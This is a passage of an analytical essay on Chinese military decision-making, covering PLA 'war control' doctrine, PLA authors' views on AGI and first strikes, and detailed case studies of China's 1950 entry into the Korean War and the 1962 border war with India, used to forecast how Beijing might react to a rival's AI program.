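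War control gives China's political leaders reasons to hold the generals back, but also a reason to strike early, because a side that dominates the first days can, in theory, decide how far the war goes. This is the theory's weakest point, because steps that Chinese planners regard as control could look to an opponent like escalation. If the PLA disabled American satellites to keep a war over Taiwan short, and some of those satellites also warned of nuclear attack, Washington might conclude that something much worse was coming. This danger is more worrying because Scobell found that Chinese leaders tend to trust in their ability to manage a calculated risk.

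The same problem would affect an attack on an AI project. A planner trained in war control might favor a small, deniable cyberattack on a datacenter, assuming Washington would recognize that it was limited. But if the United States saw the project as vital to its future, it might not care how small the attack was.

### What PLA authors write about AI

Most Chinese military writing on AI is about using it. The PLA divides its modernization into mechanization (modern equipment), informatization (linking the equipment in networks) and intelligentization (adding AI and related technologies). In 2020 the Party decided to pursue all three at once, with a target date of 2027. Stokes cites an analysis of 343 PLA equipment contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found AI spending in areas including autonomous vehicles, maintenance, electronic warfare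 and target recognition. When Stokes testified to a congressional commission in early 2024, there was little public evidence that the PLA had AI systems in service.

Stokes expects the PLA to use AI in cyberattacks on an opponent's command systems, and says that better cyber capabilities would also let the PLA try to disrupt the opponent's own AI. Attacking a military AI system during a war would fit easily into systems destruction. If a commercial datacenter were running such a system, the PLA might well target it too. The PLA would then be attacking the datacenter for its role in the war, which is different from attacking a laboratory to stop it from finishing a model.

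Stokes also thinks Beijing will hesitate to let AI make strategic or political decisions, because the technology is immature and the Party insists on tight control, especially of nuclear weapons. The 2020 textbook similarly treats intelligentization as inseparable from Party leadership.

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations published the most striking Chinese military discussion of AGI on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI," which has caused confusion over how much Beijing cares about AGI. Rong and Hu avoid this ambiguity by using the English abbreviation after the first mention, and they clearly mean human-level AI.

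Rong and Hu expect AGI's largest effects to come from speeding up science and technology, which is close to what people in Silicon Valley expect. They reject the view that it would merely improve existing weapons. They also think AGI would make attack easier than defense, which would make striking first the best defense. They warn that this would create new security dilemmas, in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other, and make war more likely. They add that nobody has experience with AGI in battle, which makes it easy to overestimate an opponent, and that humans may be unable to control something more intelligent than themselves.

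Rong and Hu end by calling for learning how to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. The Chinese word they use means a sudden military assault, so they fear an attack that uses AGI, not a rival's acquisition of it. They never suggest bombing or sabotaging anyone's research, though a reader could extend their reasoning to conclude that if an AGI attack would leave no time to respond, the safest time to act is before the system exists. No prominent PLA text is known to treat a rival's civilian AI program as a first shot. Rong and Hu's article also didn't start a visible debate. PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 mostly discussed practical matters such as procurement and how to deploy models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

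This silence is only moderately reassuring, because officers who had written plans for sabotaging American AI projects would be very unlikely to publish them in a newspaper. The article does show that at least two well-placed military academics took AGI seriously by early 2025 and saw how it could create pressure to strike first.

### A taste for surprise, or ordinary advice

Some American analysts read this material as favoring surprise attack. Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military, said that China is more likely to launch a massive preemptive strike in a crisis because it believes it is much weaker than the United States, according to the news site Breaking Defense. *China's PLA Sees Value in Pre-emptive Strike Strategy*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, summarizes a report that reached a similar conclusion about Taiwan. It cites Zheng Shenxia, then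 chief of staff of the PLA's air force, who believed that China's chances of victory there would be "limited" unless it struck first. On this reading, the political first shot is an excuse prepared in advance, and *houfa zhiren* is mostly meant for foreign audiences.

Others read China's doctrine on striking first as advice that any competent army gives. The US Army also lists surprise and the offensive among its principles of war, and few people infer from this that the United States is about to attack. According to CCAS, an Indian research center, former PLA officer Song Zhongping told the *South China Morning Post* that the PLA will fight back only after someone else fires the first shot, but that it should then be able to paralyze the enemy. Song's assurance means little if a political act can count as the first shot.

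Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese government has rendered *houfa zhiren* as "post-emptive strike" and, in 2019, as "post-strike response," while the English edition of the 2001 textbook says China gains mastery by striking only after the enemy has struck. The Chinese phrase refers only to acting later, not to an enemy strike, so the English versions imply more restraint than the original. Translation can also make the PLA sound more aggressive. The word for "active" in "active defense" can equally be translated as "proactive," and Song says the two English terms stand for a single Chinese concept. *Weishe*, the usual word for deterrence, also covers threats meant to force an opponent to do something, so a passage about "deterring" Taiwan may describe coercion.

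Most of these texts are better read as ordinary military advice, because they are written to teach officers how to think about a campaign. The actual war plans are secret. A professor may recommend hitting an enemy's satellites on the first day of a war, but the Party's leaders decide whether to fight, and they may ignore the textbooks. Stevens's description of China as strategically defensive and tactically offensive has the same limit, since it mainly covers what happens after leaders choose to fight.

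Wortzel's point about weakness can hold alongside Johnston's theory, which implies that a weaker China would be cautious, because the two apply to different situations. A weak state has good reason to avoid war when it can, but if it becomes convinced that war is coming anyway, it has more to gain than a strong state from striking first. The Project 2049 Institute describes Chinese doctrine similarly. Under that doctrine, China should use force cautiously and only when confident of winning, but it will respond to an attack or a challenge to its sovereignty even against a stronger enemy. An American lead in AI would therefore be most likely to provoke a first strike if Chinese leaders already expected a war over something else, such as Taiwan, and thought the lead would soon make that war unwinnable.

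## China's entry into the Korean War, 1950

In October 1950 China went to war with the United States, which had a much richer economy, a modern air force and about 300 nuclear warheads. The PRC was one year old and had no nuclear weapons and hardly any aircraft. Russian archives and published Chinese documents let historians follow the decision almost day by day, and they show that China's leaders changed their minds several times in less than three weeks.

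### From the border army to Inchon

Mao had not wanted a war in Korea. In December 1949 he told the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, that China needed three to five years of peace. When North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, came to Beijing in May 1950 and said that Stalin had approved an invasion of South Korea, Mao doubted him and sent Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, to the Soviet embassy to check. Stalin had approved, provided that China agreed. According to Hwang's *The Role and Responsibilities of China and the Former Soviet Union in the Korean War* (2010), Stalin also said that if the Americans intervened, China should send troops and the Soviet Union would supply weapons.

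North Korea attacked on 25 June. Two days later President Harry Truman announced he was sending the US Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait, which blocked the PRC's planned invasion of Taiwan. On 2 July Zhou told Stalin that Chinese soldiers disguised as Koreans would fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the prewar border between the two Koreas. He asked for Soviet air cover, and Stalin promised to do his best. On 7 July the Central Military Commission created the Northeast Border Defense Army, with four armies and three artillery divisions, and ordered it to be in place near Korea by 5 August.

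Donggil Kim's *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016) uses Russian and Chinese records to show that Mao soon stopped treating a crossing of the 38th parallel as a condition for sending troops. On 12 July Mao told a North Korean general that 320,000 Chinese soldiers were ready if Pyongyang wanted them. In August he told a Soviet visitor that with Chinese help the Koreans could "mince" thirty to forty American divisions. Stalin had not taken up the offer, and on 26 August Zhou complained that China had formed the border army to help push the South Korean government into the sea but had not used it.

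At that point North Korea was winning, so joining the war seemed to carry little risk. In a companion article, *New insights into Mao's initial strategic consideration towards the Korean War intervention* (2016), Kim argues that Mao mainly wanted a quick victory in Korea to steady his government. Chinese city dwellers were withdrawing their savings and hoarding rice, and rumors spread that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who had fled to Taiwan, was coming back.

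On 15 September American-led United Nations (UN) forces landed at Inchon, a port near Seoul, far behind the North Korean army. That army soon collapsed. Intervening would now mean rescuing the losing side, and Chinese enthusiasm for it faded. On 21 September Mao told Zhou and Gao Gang, the Party's chief in northeast China, not to let anyone know that China intended to send troops.

### Three weeks in October

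South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel on 30 September, and the next day Stalin asked Mao to send at least five or six divisions. On the afternoon of 2 October, most of the Party leaders at a meeting in Beijing opposed sending troops. That night Mao told Stalin that it would be better to wait.

At about one in the morning on 3 October, Zhou sent for the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would send troops to defend North Korea if UN forces crossed the parallel. Zhou needed an intermediary because Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations. The Indians told the British that China would not react if only South Koreans crossed, but Donggil Kim found no Chinese document to support this. Most American officials thought the warning was a bluff, and many distrusted Panikkar. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said hesitating would be the greater risk and it was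 too late to stop the advance.

On 4 October most of those at a larger meeting in Beijing still opposed war. They said the country was exhausted, land reform was unfinished, armed rebels were still at large and American weapons were far better. On the morning of 5 October Mao won over Peng Dehuai, the general he wanted as commander. That afternoon Peng told the Politburo that if American forces reached the Yalu River on the border, they could find an excuse to attack China at any time. According to one participant, Mao also left the room to see a Soviet representative and came back comparing China to the third horse in a team whose other two horses insisted on running. The Politburo then agreed to fight, on the understanding that Soviet help would follow.

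American troops crossed the 38th parallel on 7 October. On 8 October Mao ordered the creation of the Chinese People's Volunteers, in reality regular PLA units, and told Stalin and Kim Il Sung that China would enter the war. The same day Zhou left to see Stalin at his house on the Black Sea, taking one plan for intervening and another for staying out.

Stalin told Zhou Enlai on 11 October that Soviet aircraft could not support Chinese troops for another two to two and a half months. Zhou and Stalin then sent Mao a joint telegram advising that Chinese troops should not cross the border. Mao replied, "I agree with your decision," in a telegram sent by the Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Roshchin, on 12 October. Mao halted the army, and Stalin told Kim Il Sung to prepare to evacuate.

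A day later the Politburo reversed itself again. Mao telegraphed Zhou that China should and must enter the war, because it would gain a great deal by fighting and lose a great deal by staying out (translation from commonprogram.science). Stalin confirmed that Soviet aircraft would protect China's territory but would not fight over Korea for the time being. Mao briefly delayed the operation again on 17 October, and Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on the night of 19 October.

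China's initial plan was defensive. Mao hoped that UN forces would stop when they met Chinese troops, leaving China a buffer in northern Korea and six months to train with Soviet weapons. On 21 October he told Peng to attack South Korean units instead. The first campaign lasted from 25 October to 8 November, after which the Chinese pulled back to lure the Americans north. On 25 November they attacked in great force and drove the UN armies back down the peninsula. By early December the Central Military Commission aimed to force the United States out of Korea entirely.

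### Mao's two telegrams of 2 October

For several years historians thought that Mao had decided by 2 October to enter the war. A volume of his papers, which Party editors published in 1987 for internal circulation, included a telegram to Stalin with that date. In it, Mao wrote that China had decided to send soldiers as volunteers and would start moving twelve divisions into Korea on 15 October. They would stay on the defensive until Soviet weapons arrived and then counterattack. He accepted that the United States might declare war and bomb Chinese cities.

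A message of the same date in the Russian archives is nearly the opposite. Roshchin (1950) forwarded it in a ciphered telegram to "Filippov," Stalin's code name. In this version, Mao wrote that sending troops "may entail extremely serious consequences." He argued that the PLA was badly equipped, that a war with America could drag in the Soviet Union and ruin China's plans for rebuilding, and that North Korea should accept a temporary defeat and turn to guerrilla war. Roshchin added that he didn't yet understand why the Chinese had changed their position.

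The Russian scholar Alexandre Mansourov suggested that the Chinese text might be misdated, unsent or falsified. Party archivists then searched for the original and found it, in Mao's handwriting. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua saw it and described it in the Cold War International History Project's *More New Evidence On the Cold War in Asia*. Both texts therefore appear genuine. In Donggil Kim's reconstruction, Mao drafted the Chinese text on the morning of 2 October, met opposition from his colleagues that afternoon, and gave Roshchin the other text that night without sending the draft.

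Historians still disagree about what the second message meant. Shen thinks Mao was delaying so that he could persuade his colleagues and get better terms from Stalin. Kim calls it a refusal, noting that Mao told a North Korean envoy the next day that China would help in any way except by sending troops, and that Stalin told Kim Il Sung that Mao had refused. But Mao also said in the message that the leadership had not made a final decision, and offered to send Zhou to talk. He seems to have wanted to fight, failed to win agreement at a meeting, and kept the question open.

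The decision was therefore much less settled than the 1987 volume suggested. Chinese official histories made it look even more settled by calling the intervention a "brilliant decision" and leaving out the disagreements, according to an earlier bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. Historians also depend on what Party editors choose to release. Kraus (2012) warns in *Zhou Enlai and China's Response to the Korean War*, a collection of Zhou's translated papers, that readers will always have to wonder what is missing.

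### Why China fought

Allen Whiting gave the classic explanation in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), based on Chinese newspapers and broadcasts and on Western intelligence. He argued that China reacted reluctantly to a threat to its border, first trying to deter the United States from entering North Korea and then fighting when deterrence failed. Later scholars called this a double failure because each government misjudged how the other saw the situation. Ovodenko's *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) adds that many American officials grew more worried as the warnings mounted, but not enough to change course.

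Whiting argued that China would have stayed out of the war if UN forces had stopped at the 38th parallel, and events after the Inchon landing fit his account well. Chinese leaders looked for a compromise in September, issued a warning in early October and agreed to fight on 5 October, as UN forces advanced. But Whiting also thought that serious military preparations began only after the landing, whereas Mao was already offering troops in July, when the Americans were retreating. This doesn't refute Whiting's larger claim, because by late September Mao's eagerness had faded and he thought the Americans might settle.

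Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, objected that Whiting had reduced China to reacting to American moves. In his view, Mao resolved early to fight because he wanted to defeat the United States, promote revolution in Asia and keep up the momentum of the revolution at home. The offers of July and August support Chen, as does Mao's remark in the draft telegram that a North Korean defeat would harm the whole East. But Mao called off the intervention on 12 October because he lacked aircraft, which a leader with a firm revolutionary purpose would hardly have done. Chen also believed that Mao had sent the draft, which made Mao's resolve look steadier to him than it was.

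The political scientist Thomas Christensen proposed a third explanation in *Threats, Assurances, and the Last Chance for Peace* (1992), arguing that Mao feared a long-term American threat more than an immediate invasion. If American troops stayed on the Yalu, China would have to guard a long border for years while the United States chose when to attack, perhaps from Taiwan as well. Chinese leaders expressed this preventive motive more than once. Gao Gang warned in August that the Americans would build up their forces in Korea and then attack China. On 13 October Mao told Roshchin that northeast China would face a "constant menace." Stalin encouraged this thinking in a message described in The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*, arguing that if war was inevitable it should come now, before Japan recovered as an American ally.

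Christensen's account best explains why China fought without air cover, since waiting for aircraft would have meant letting the Americans reach the border. But Mao saw the same long-term danger on 2 and 12 October and chose to wait both times. He also had reason to think time would help China, because its soldiers would have Soviet weapons in six months. Fear of the long-term danger made intervention attractive to him, but it doesn't explain why he chose it on the 13th rather than the 12th.

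*China's Use of Military Force* (Scobell 2003) looks to culture and to relations between soldiers and politicians, and argues that Chinese statesmen have often been willing to use force while soldiers have been more reluctant. Some evidence from 1950 supports this. Lin Biao, one of the most successful PLA commanders, warned that an American division had ten to twenty times the firepower of a Chinese one, and Peng opposed the war until Mao persuaded him. But civilians opposed it too, and Zhou agreed with Stalin not to fight. Peng, a soldier, then made the case for war at both decisive Politburo meetings. The cultural part of Scobell's argument fits the evidence better. Gao Gang asked his commanders whether it was wiser to fight the Americans outside China or wait for them to invade, which made sending an army into another country sound like self-defense. But Gao could have meant this literally,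 so it doesn't show that culture changed the decision.

The reversal between 12 and 13 October is the hardest part of the decision to explain, because neither Stalin's terms nor the threat to the border had changed much overnight. But Peng and Gao had returned to Beijing. According to Donggil Kim, Peng argued that if UN forces found Chinese troops ahead of them, they would halt near the line from Pyongyang to Wonsan, across Korea's narrow waist, giving China a buffer without a battle. Peng had some grounds for this, since American orders kept non-Korean troops well short of the Yalu, and on 10 October Zhou had received a British assurance that only Koreans would go near the border. Washington and London meant these limits to keep China out of the war, but the limits made intervention look less risky.

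Kim calls this expectation the principal reason for the decision. It probably won over the doubters, but it can't be the whole explanation. On 19 October Peng learned that General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, had lifted the limit, and the Chinese crossed that evening anyway. Peng thought he could still form a line farther north.

Other historians put the alliance with Moscow first. Shen (2020), in *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War*, accepts that Mao had several motives but stresses that he needed to keep Stalin's trust. *Reconsidering China's Decision to Enter the Korean War* (2023) also treats relations with Moscow as the strongest influence. Soviet pressure clearly mattered on 5 October, but it is a weaker explanation for 13 October, because Stalin had just agreed that China could stay out. Shen argues that Mao didn't believe Stalin really meant to give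 up North Korea. According to a USC U.S.-China Institute review of Shen's work, Mao also feared that the defeated North Koreans would retreat into Manchuria (northeast China) and bring the war with them.

Border security, present and future, best explains why North Korea's survival mattered so much to Beijing. China's leaders changed their minds about intervening as the expected risks and losses changed. They were keen when North Korea was winning, hesitated after Inchon, backed out when Stalin withheld his aircraft, and went in when Peng offered a plan that seemed likely to hold part of the country with few losses.

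### How large a risk China took

China risked a nuclear attack by entering the war. *China versus the United States*, a book chapter on why the PRC confronted a nuclear power, finds that Chinese leaders played down American nuclear weapons in public but took them very seriously in private. The chapter argues that they reduced the danger by keeping the war small. China could do little harm to the United States outside Korea, so Washington had less reason to use its most destructive weapons. Chinese leaders planned to attack South Korean units first. They also called their soldiers volunteers, and Peng told his officers that China did not intend to declare war on America. The label can't have fooled American commanders for long, but it made a declared war easier for both governments to avoid.

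Mao could not rely on China's other protection, the Soviet alliance. Stueck notes in a review of Shen's *Mao, Stalin and the Korean War* that Stalin's July promise of air cover had been very general. Soviet pilots began operating over the Yalu only in November, after Chinese troops had entered Korea and shown that they could fight. China therefore took its largest step, entering the war, when it had the least protection. In late 1950 it began moving industrial machinery away from the coast, which suggests that its leaders did not feel safe.

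China's leaders hoped to hold a line without much fighting, but within six weeks they were in a major war that lasted until 1953. This fits Scobell's view that Chinese leaders take calculated risks. It also suggests that the size of the war is a poor measure of how much risk they meant to take, since on 13 October they were choosing something much smaller.

### What a forecaster can use

Zhou's warning came after a meeting at which the prevailing view was against sending troops, and hours after Mao had advised Stalin to wait. Washington was wrong to dismiss the warning, but it would also have been wrong to conclude that China had already decided to intervene. A similar warning today should raise the estimated probability that China will use force a good deal, but it should not be treated as a commitment.

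Signs of disagreement in Beijing deserve less weight than they usually get. Most of the leaders at the meetings of 2 and 4 October opposed entering the war, but China entered it anyway. On 12 October, an analyst who could read all of Mao's correspondence would have predicted that China would stay out, but its troops crossed the Yalu a week later.

China may also act close to its borders and disguise its role again. In Korea, it fought where its soldiers could arrive on foot, and it called them volunteers, which left both sides room to back away. The case is not evidence that China would attack a stronger country's homeland, and in 1950 it had no means to reach the United States.

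Other conditions were specific to 1950. The Chinese government had barely finished a civil war and feared that a foreign army might help its enemies return. The Soviet Union urged it to fight and offered some protection if the war spread, and China already had hundreds of thousands of soldiers near the border. Most importantly, the US-led army was advancing and would have reached the Yalu if China had delayed a few more weeks. China's leaders had already chosen twice to wait, and might well have kept waiting without that deadline.

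## The border war with India, 1962

In autumn 1962 China fought India for a month in the Himalayas, won easily, declared a unilateral ceasefire and withdrew from much of the land it had captured. Because China chose when to start and when to stop, this war shows better than Korea what its leaders thought a limited attack could achieve.

### Two disputed sectors and a revolt

China and India disputed two widely separated stretches of border. In the east, India claimed everything up to the McMahon Line, which a British official had drawn at a conference in 1914. China's delegate had not signed the resulting treaty, and the PRC claimed about 90,000 square kilometers south of the line. In the west, both countries claimed Aksai Chin, a desolate plateau that India considered part of Kashmir. China had built a road there, which *Concentrating Forces and Audacious Action* (Wortzel, 2003) describes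 as the only developed link between Xinjiang and Tibet.

Each side already held the sector it needed more. In April 1960 Zhou Enlai visited India and hinted at a swap in which China would drop its eastern claim and India its western one. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, refused, arguing that a legal border already existed and that China had to leave Aksai Chin.

By then the two governments had also fallen out over Tibet. India had at first made China's occupation of Tibet easier. *“Suppressing Rebellion in Tibet” and the China-India Border War* (2017) describes how India let Beijing ship 2,500 tons of rice through Calcutta in 1952 to feed the PLA garrison. In 1954 India formally recognized Tibet as Chinese. But on 10 March 1959 a revolt broke out in Lhasa, Tibet's capital. The PLA crushed it, and the Dalai Lama, Tibet's Buddhist leader, fled to India, followed by thousands of refugees.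 Nehru gave him asylum. Chinese troops moved to seal the frontier as Indian troops moved toward it from the other side, and they clashed in August and October. Mao then had his forces pull back 20 kilometers and stop patrolling near the line, which kept the border fairly calm for about two years.

### The forward policy

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel, 2008) describes how China and India each moved into unoccupied parts of the disputed border. By late 1961 Indian intelligence had reported that China had set up as many as 21 new posts in the west, which gave it another 4,600 square kilometers. Another 9,000 square kilometers remained unoccupied. In November 1961 Nehru ordered the army to establish more posts in the disputed areas, a decision that became known as the *forward policy*. By the summer of 1962 India had added 36 posts in the west, some of them behind Chinese positions, and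 occupied 3,000 square kilometers. It added another 34 posts in the east.

The troops at these posts were few and lightly armed. Indian leaders accepted the risk because they assumed that China would not use force against them even where it could. Chinese soldiers at first withdrew when they met a new post, which seemed to confirm the assumption. Mao had earlier halted patrols to calm the border, and according to ThePrint, this had also encouraged the assumption.

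Fravel argues that China attacked because it was losing ground in this dispute. He measures a state's position by how much of the disputed land it holds and how well it can project force there. He thinks China was declining on both measures, because India was taking land and putting more military pressure on the border. Even so, the PLA remained much stronger in the mountains. Whiting (1975) remarked that India's tiny reinforcements could hardly be viewed as a strategic threat to China.

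China's other troubles made the loss look worse than it was. The country was recovering from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed drive to industrialize. Unrest broke out in Xinjiang in the spring of 1962, and on Taiwan Chiang Kai-shek was preparing to invade the mainland. In June Zhou complained that the Americans, Chiang and the Soviets were all exploiting China's difficulties. To China's leaders, a few dozen huts in the mountains looked like part of a wider attempt to take advantage of the country's weakness.

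### From armed coexistence to war

Garver's *China's Decision for War with India in 1962* reconstructs the decision from Chinese memoirs and histories, mostly from the 1990s. Soon after the forward policy began, Mao compared India's posts to pawns pushed across the river in Chinese chess and told his commanders to set out a few pawns too. By July 1962 he had settled on a policy of "armed coexistence." Chinese troops were to hold their ground but try hard to avoid bloodshed. If Indian posts surrounded a Chinese one, they were to build more posts around the Indian ones. They were to prepare to defend themselves only if Indian troops ignored warnings and came within 50 meters. Mao insisted that Chinese troops not fire first without his personal approval.

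Zhou was also worried about a second war on the coast. In late May he sent Wang Bingnan, China's ambassador in Warsaw, back to his post to find out whether Washington would support Chiang's invasion. On 23 June the American ambassador, John Cabot, told Wang that the United States had no intention of supporting it under present circumstances. A U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the Soviet ambassador in Washington was told the same. Wang later learned that the assurance had played a "very big role" in Beijing's decisions. Washington meant the assurance to prevent a war over Taiwan, but it also removed one of China's reasons for caution in the Himalayas.

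China kept trying to talk while its warnings grew sharper. In July Foreign Minister Chen Yi asked India's defense minister, Krishna Menon, for talks on preventing clashes. Menon replied that there was no border problem. The same month the Party's newspaper urged India to rein in "at the brink of the precipice." By September Beijing was warning that if India played with fire, fire would consume it.

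The crisis reached its critical point at Thag La, a ridge in the eastern sector near Bhutan. In June India had placed a post at Dhola, below the ridge but north of the McMahon Line as originally mapped. On 8 September Chinese troops surrounded the post. Garver puts their number at 800, while Wortzel says there were about 60 and the Indian commander reported 600. According to Wortzel, Delhi knew by 14 September that the commander's figure was exaggerated but still went ahead with a plan to drive the Chinese off the ridge.

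In early October, probably on the 6th, Mao told Zhou and Defense Minister Lin Biao that armed coexistence wasn't working. The leadership approved a large attack in principle that day. Mao told a meeting of commanders that the PLA had to "knock Nehru to the negotiating table," and that fighting well would secure at least thirty years of peace. A Chinese diplomat whom Fravel cites remembered a more modest aim of ten years of stability on the border.

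On 10 October Indian troops trying to outflank Thag La fought a Chinese battalion. Garver puts the Chinese dead at eleven, Wortzel at five. Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to stand with China. Chinese leaders thought he did so because he wanted their support over Cuba. The Politburo approved the war plan on 18 October and set the attack for the 20th. Snow would soon block the passes, and India might be better prepared by the next summer.

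Chinese planners put their main effort in the east, although Aksai Chin, in the west, mattered more to China. One reason was that roads in the west were poor. The planners also wanted a big battle, because beating a small force would not teach India enough of a lesson, and India could rush more troops to the east. This is good evidence that the war was meant as punishment, since an army that only wanted land would have concentrated on the land it wanted. Mao also considered letting the Indians advance a little further first, so that China's claim of self-defense would convince more people.

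The sources for these scenes may be unreliable or incomplete. Many of Mao's remarks come from a popular book by two PLA veterans, which the authorities banned soon after it appeared. Garver suspects they did so because it quoted Mao too fully. His sources mention no opposition to the war in October, but China's official histories of the decision to enter the Korean War had also left out the opposition to it.

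### Two offensives and a withdrawal

By Wortzel's count, about 10,000 Chinese soldiers faced 16,000 Indians in the east on 20 October, and 6,300 Chinese faced 6,000 Indians in the west. The Indians were short of winter clothing and food, and in the west many were scattered among about 40 outposts. The PLA concentrated its troops and overran these positions one at a time. In the east it destroyed India's 7th Brigade, a force of about 3,000, in a single day and captured its commander. It took the town of Tawang on 23 October.

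Zhou proposed talks the next day, and a lull of about three weeks followed. Nehru refused the terms and sent reinforcements. The PLA brought in two more divisions, raising its strength in the east to about 25,000 against 22,000 Indians. On 14 November Indian troops attacked again near Tawang and at Walong, close to Burma. The Chinese took Walong on the 16th and launched their main assault on the 18th. India's defenses in the east collapsed within days, and Chinese soldiers came within about 30 kilometers of Tezpur, a town on the plains of Assam.

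Shortly before midnight on 20 November, Beijing announced that it would cease fire the next day and, from 1 December, withdraw to 20 kilometers behind the line of actual control of November 1959. It gave up its gains in the east and kept Aksai Chin. In October, the staff officers who planned the campaign had proposed a quick unilateral halt, citing China's difficulties at home, so the withdrawal was planned rather than improvised after an unexpectedly easy victory.

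Chinese and Indian records of losses differ. Wortzel gives figures from Chinese archives and from the Indian Defense Ministry, and Indian Defence Review's *The Chinese Invasion* (2011) gives another Indian count.

| Losses | Source | Killed | Wounded | Missing | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Indian Defense Ministry, 1965 | 1,383 | 1,047 | 1,696 | 3,968 |
| Indian | Indian Defence Review | 1,423 | 3,078 | 1,655 | 3,587 |
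| Indian | Chinese records | 4,897 killed or wounded | (included) | – | 3,968 |
| Chinese | Chinese records | 722 | 1,697 | – | 0 |

The Chinese total for Indians killed or wounded is higher than the ministry's, but deaths among the missing would explain most of the difference if, as the Indian Defence Review says, the missing were dead.

### Right about the posts, wrong about Tibet

Garver concludes that China's leaders understood India's forward policy fairly well. They thought India was taking Chinese-held territory bit by bit, and there is little reason to call this false. They also thought, correctly, that the Indian government expected them to back down. But they attributed all of this to an Indian plan to seize Tibet, and Garver thinks they were wrong about that.

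Mao had reached this view by April 1959, when he ordered the press to attack "Indian expansionists." On 16 October 1962 General Lei Yingfu, whom the leadership had asked to study India's motives, put the wish to turn Tibet into a colony or protectorate at the top of his list, and Mao agreed. Yet India had helped block a Tibetan appeal to the United Nations in 1950 and discouraged others in 1959 and 1960. Nehru told the Dalai Lama that independence was impractical, and seems to have wanted Tibet to govern itself under Chinese sovereignty, partly because that would have limited the number of Chinese troops near India.

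Mao had some grounds for his suspicion. Between 1957 and 1961 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent Tibetan rebels about 250 tons of arms and supplies, and Garver guesses that Nehru knew roughly about this and ignored it. Zhang (2019) adds in *China's India war* that Indians generally saw Tibet as a separate country over which China had at most a loose overlordship. China and India therefore disagreed about Tibet's status, even if Nehru had no plan to take it.

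Garver attributes the misreading to two common errors. The first is explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking the pressures on them. Mao attributed Nehru's behavior to his class and British education, but Nehru was also responding to an angry parliament and press. The second is blaming others for problems one has caused. Chinese rule had done far more than India to cause the Tibetan revolt, but when Khrushchev told Mao so in October 1959, Mao replied, "No, this is Nehru's fault."

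It is harder to say how much the error mattered. Fravel can explain the attack without it, since India was taking ground whatever its reasons. Garver argues that Mao might have chosen a milder response if he had seen Nehru as a politician trying to look tough at home. Garver also argues that China's denunciations in 1959 made Nehru look weak, which helped push him into the forward policy. His account seems plausible, particularly for the size of the attack, but it can't be tested.

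Forecasting how Beijing would react to a foreign program requires estimating what Beijing would believe about the program's purpose, including things that officials in Washington know to be false. In 1962, China's leaders could count Indian posts, but they had to infer what the posts were for, and they relied on a fixed idea of what Nehru was like. Similarly, Beijing could photograph an American datacenter by satellite but would have to infer the intentions of the people who paid for it. Reassurance may not help much, since Nehru's repeated public statements that Tibet was part of China did not change Chinese leaders' view of him.

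### Maxwell and his critics

For decades the most influential account of the war was Neville Maxwell's *India's China War* (1970). Maxwell, an Australian journalist, had seen classified Indian documents, including the army's inquiry into its defeat. He argued that Nehru provoked the war by refusing to negotiate and then pushing troops into disputed land. The book suited Beijing so well that Zhou had it translated within a year. In a later essay, Maxwell added that the PRC had been ready from the start to accept the borders it inherited and to settle them by negotiation.

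Zhang calls Maxwell's interpretation one of the most misleading assessments of the war and argues that the border dispute arose largely from the quarrel over Tibet. Zhang also cites the historian Srinath Raghavan, who found from Indian archives that Nehru was much less stubborn than Maxwell claimed. Maxwell's evidence was lopsided, because he had secret papers from Delhi but only the government's public statements from Beijing, and those statements made China look more reasonable.

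Other critics think China planned the war well in advance. An article in Scroll.in argues that preparations must have begun before the forward policy, because Mao sent 80,000 soldiers with heavy equipment over some of the world's hardest terrain. That number is more than twice the total from Wortzel's figures, though it may include supply troops. China sped up its road building near the border in early 1962, but a government might do that as a precaution. According to Garver, on 8 October 1962 China ordered additional divisions to prepare to move into Tibet, which would be late for a war it had planned for years.

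The Caravan's *The Sino-Indian War Was “A Masterstroke That Placed China as the Leader of the Third World”* gives a third reading in its title. Garver's evidence counts against Third World leadership as a main motive, because Mao warned his commanders that the war would isolate China and that even some African and Asian countries would misunderstand it.

Maxwell was probably right that India's posts and its refusal to bargain set off the war. His account does less to explain why China responded with two offensives and tens of thousands of troops when it could have retaken only a few outposts.

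### How long the lesson lasted

Mao wanted to show India that China would fight, so that India would stop advancing and negotiate. India abandoned the forward policy and became much more careful around Chinese troops, but it didn't negotiate on China's terms. Formal border talks began only in 1981, and the two countries still haven't agreed on a border.

The war did not meet the stricter standard of ten stable years. In September 1967 Chinese troops attacked Indian soldiers who were building defenses at Nathu La, a mountain pass, and by Fravel's count 32 Chinese and 65 Indians died. Sources on this clash are scarce, but Fravel thinks India's military buildup helped cause it. After 1962 the Indian army had almost doubled in size and raised ten new mountain divisions. If Fravel is right, China's punishment of India led to the rearmament that helped bring on the next fight. Nearly two decades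 of quiet followed, until a standoff near Thag La in 1986. The thirty years of peace that Mao promised did come about in the sense that China and India have not fought a second war, despite the deaths at Galwan in 2020.

The war also led India to form a force of about 6,000 Tibetan soldiers and to move close to the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s, when Moscow was becoming China's most dangerous enemy. When India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, its prime minister cited China's 1962 attack in a letter to the American president. Garver thinks China might face much less of a threat from India today if China had struck less hard or not at all.

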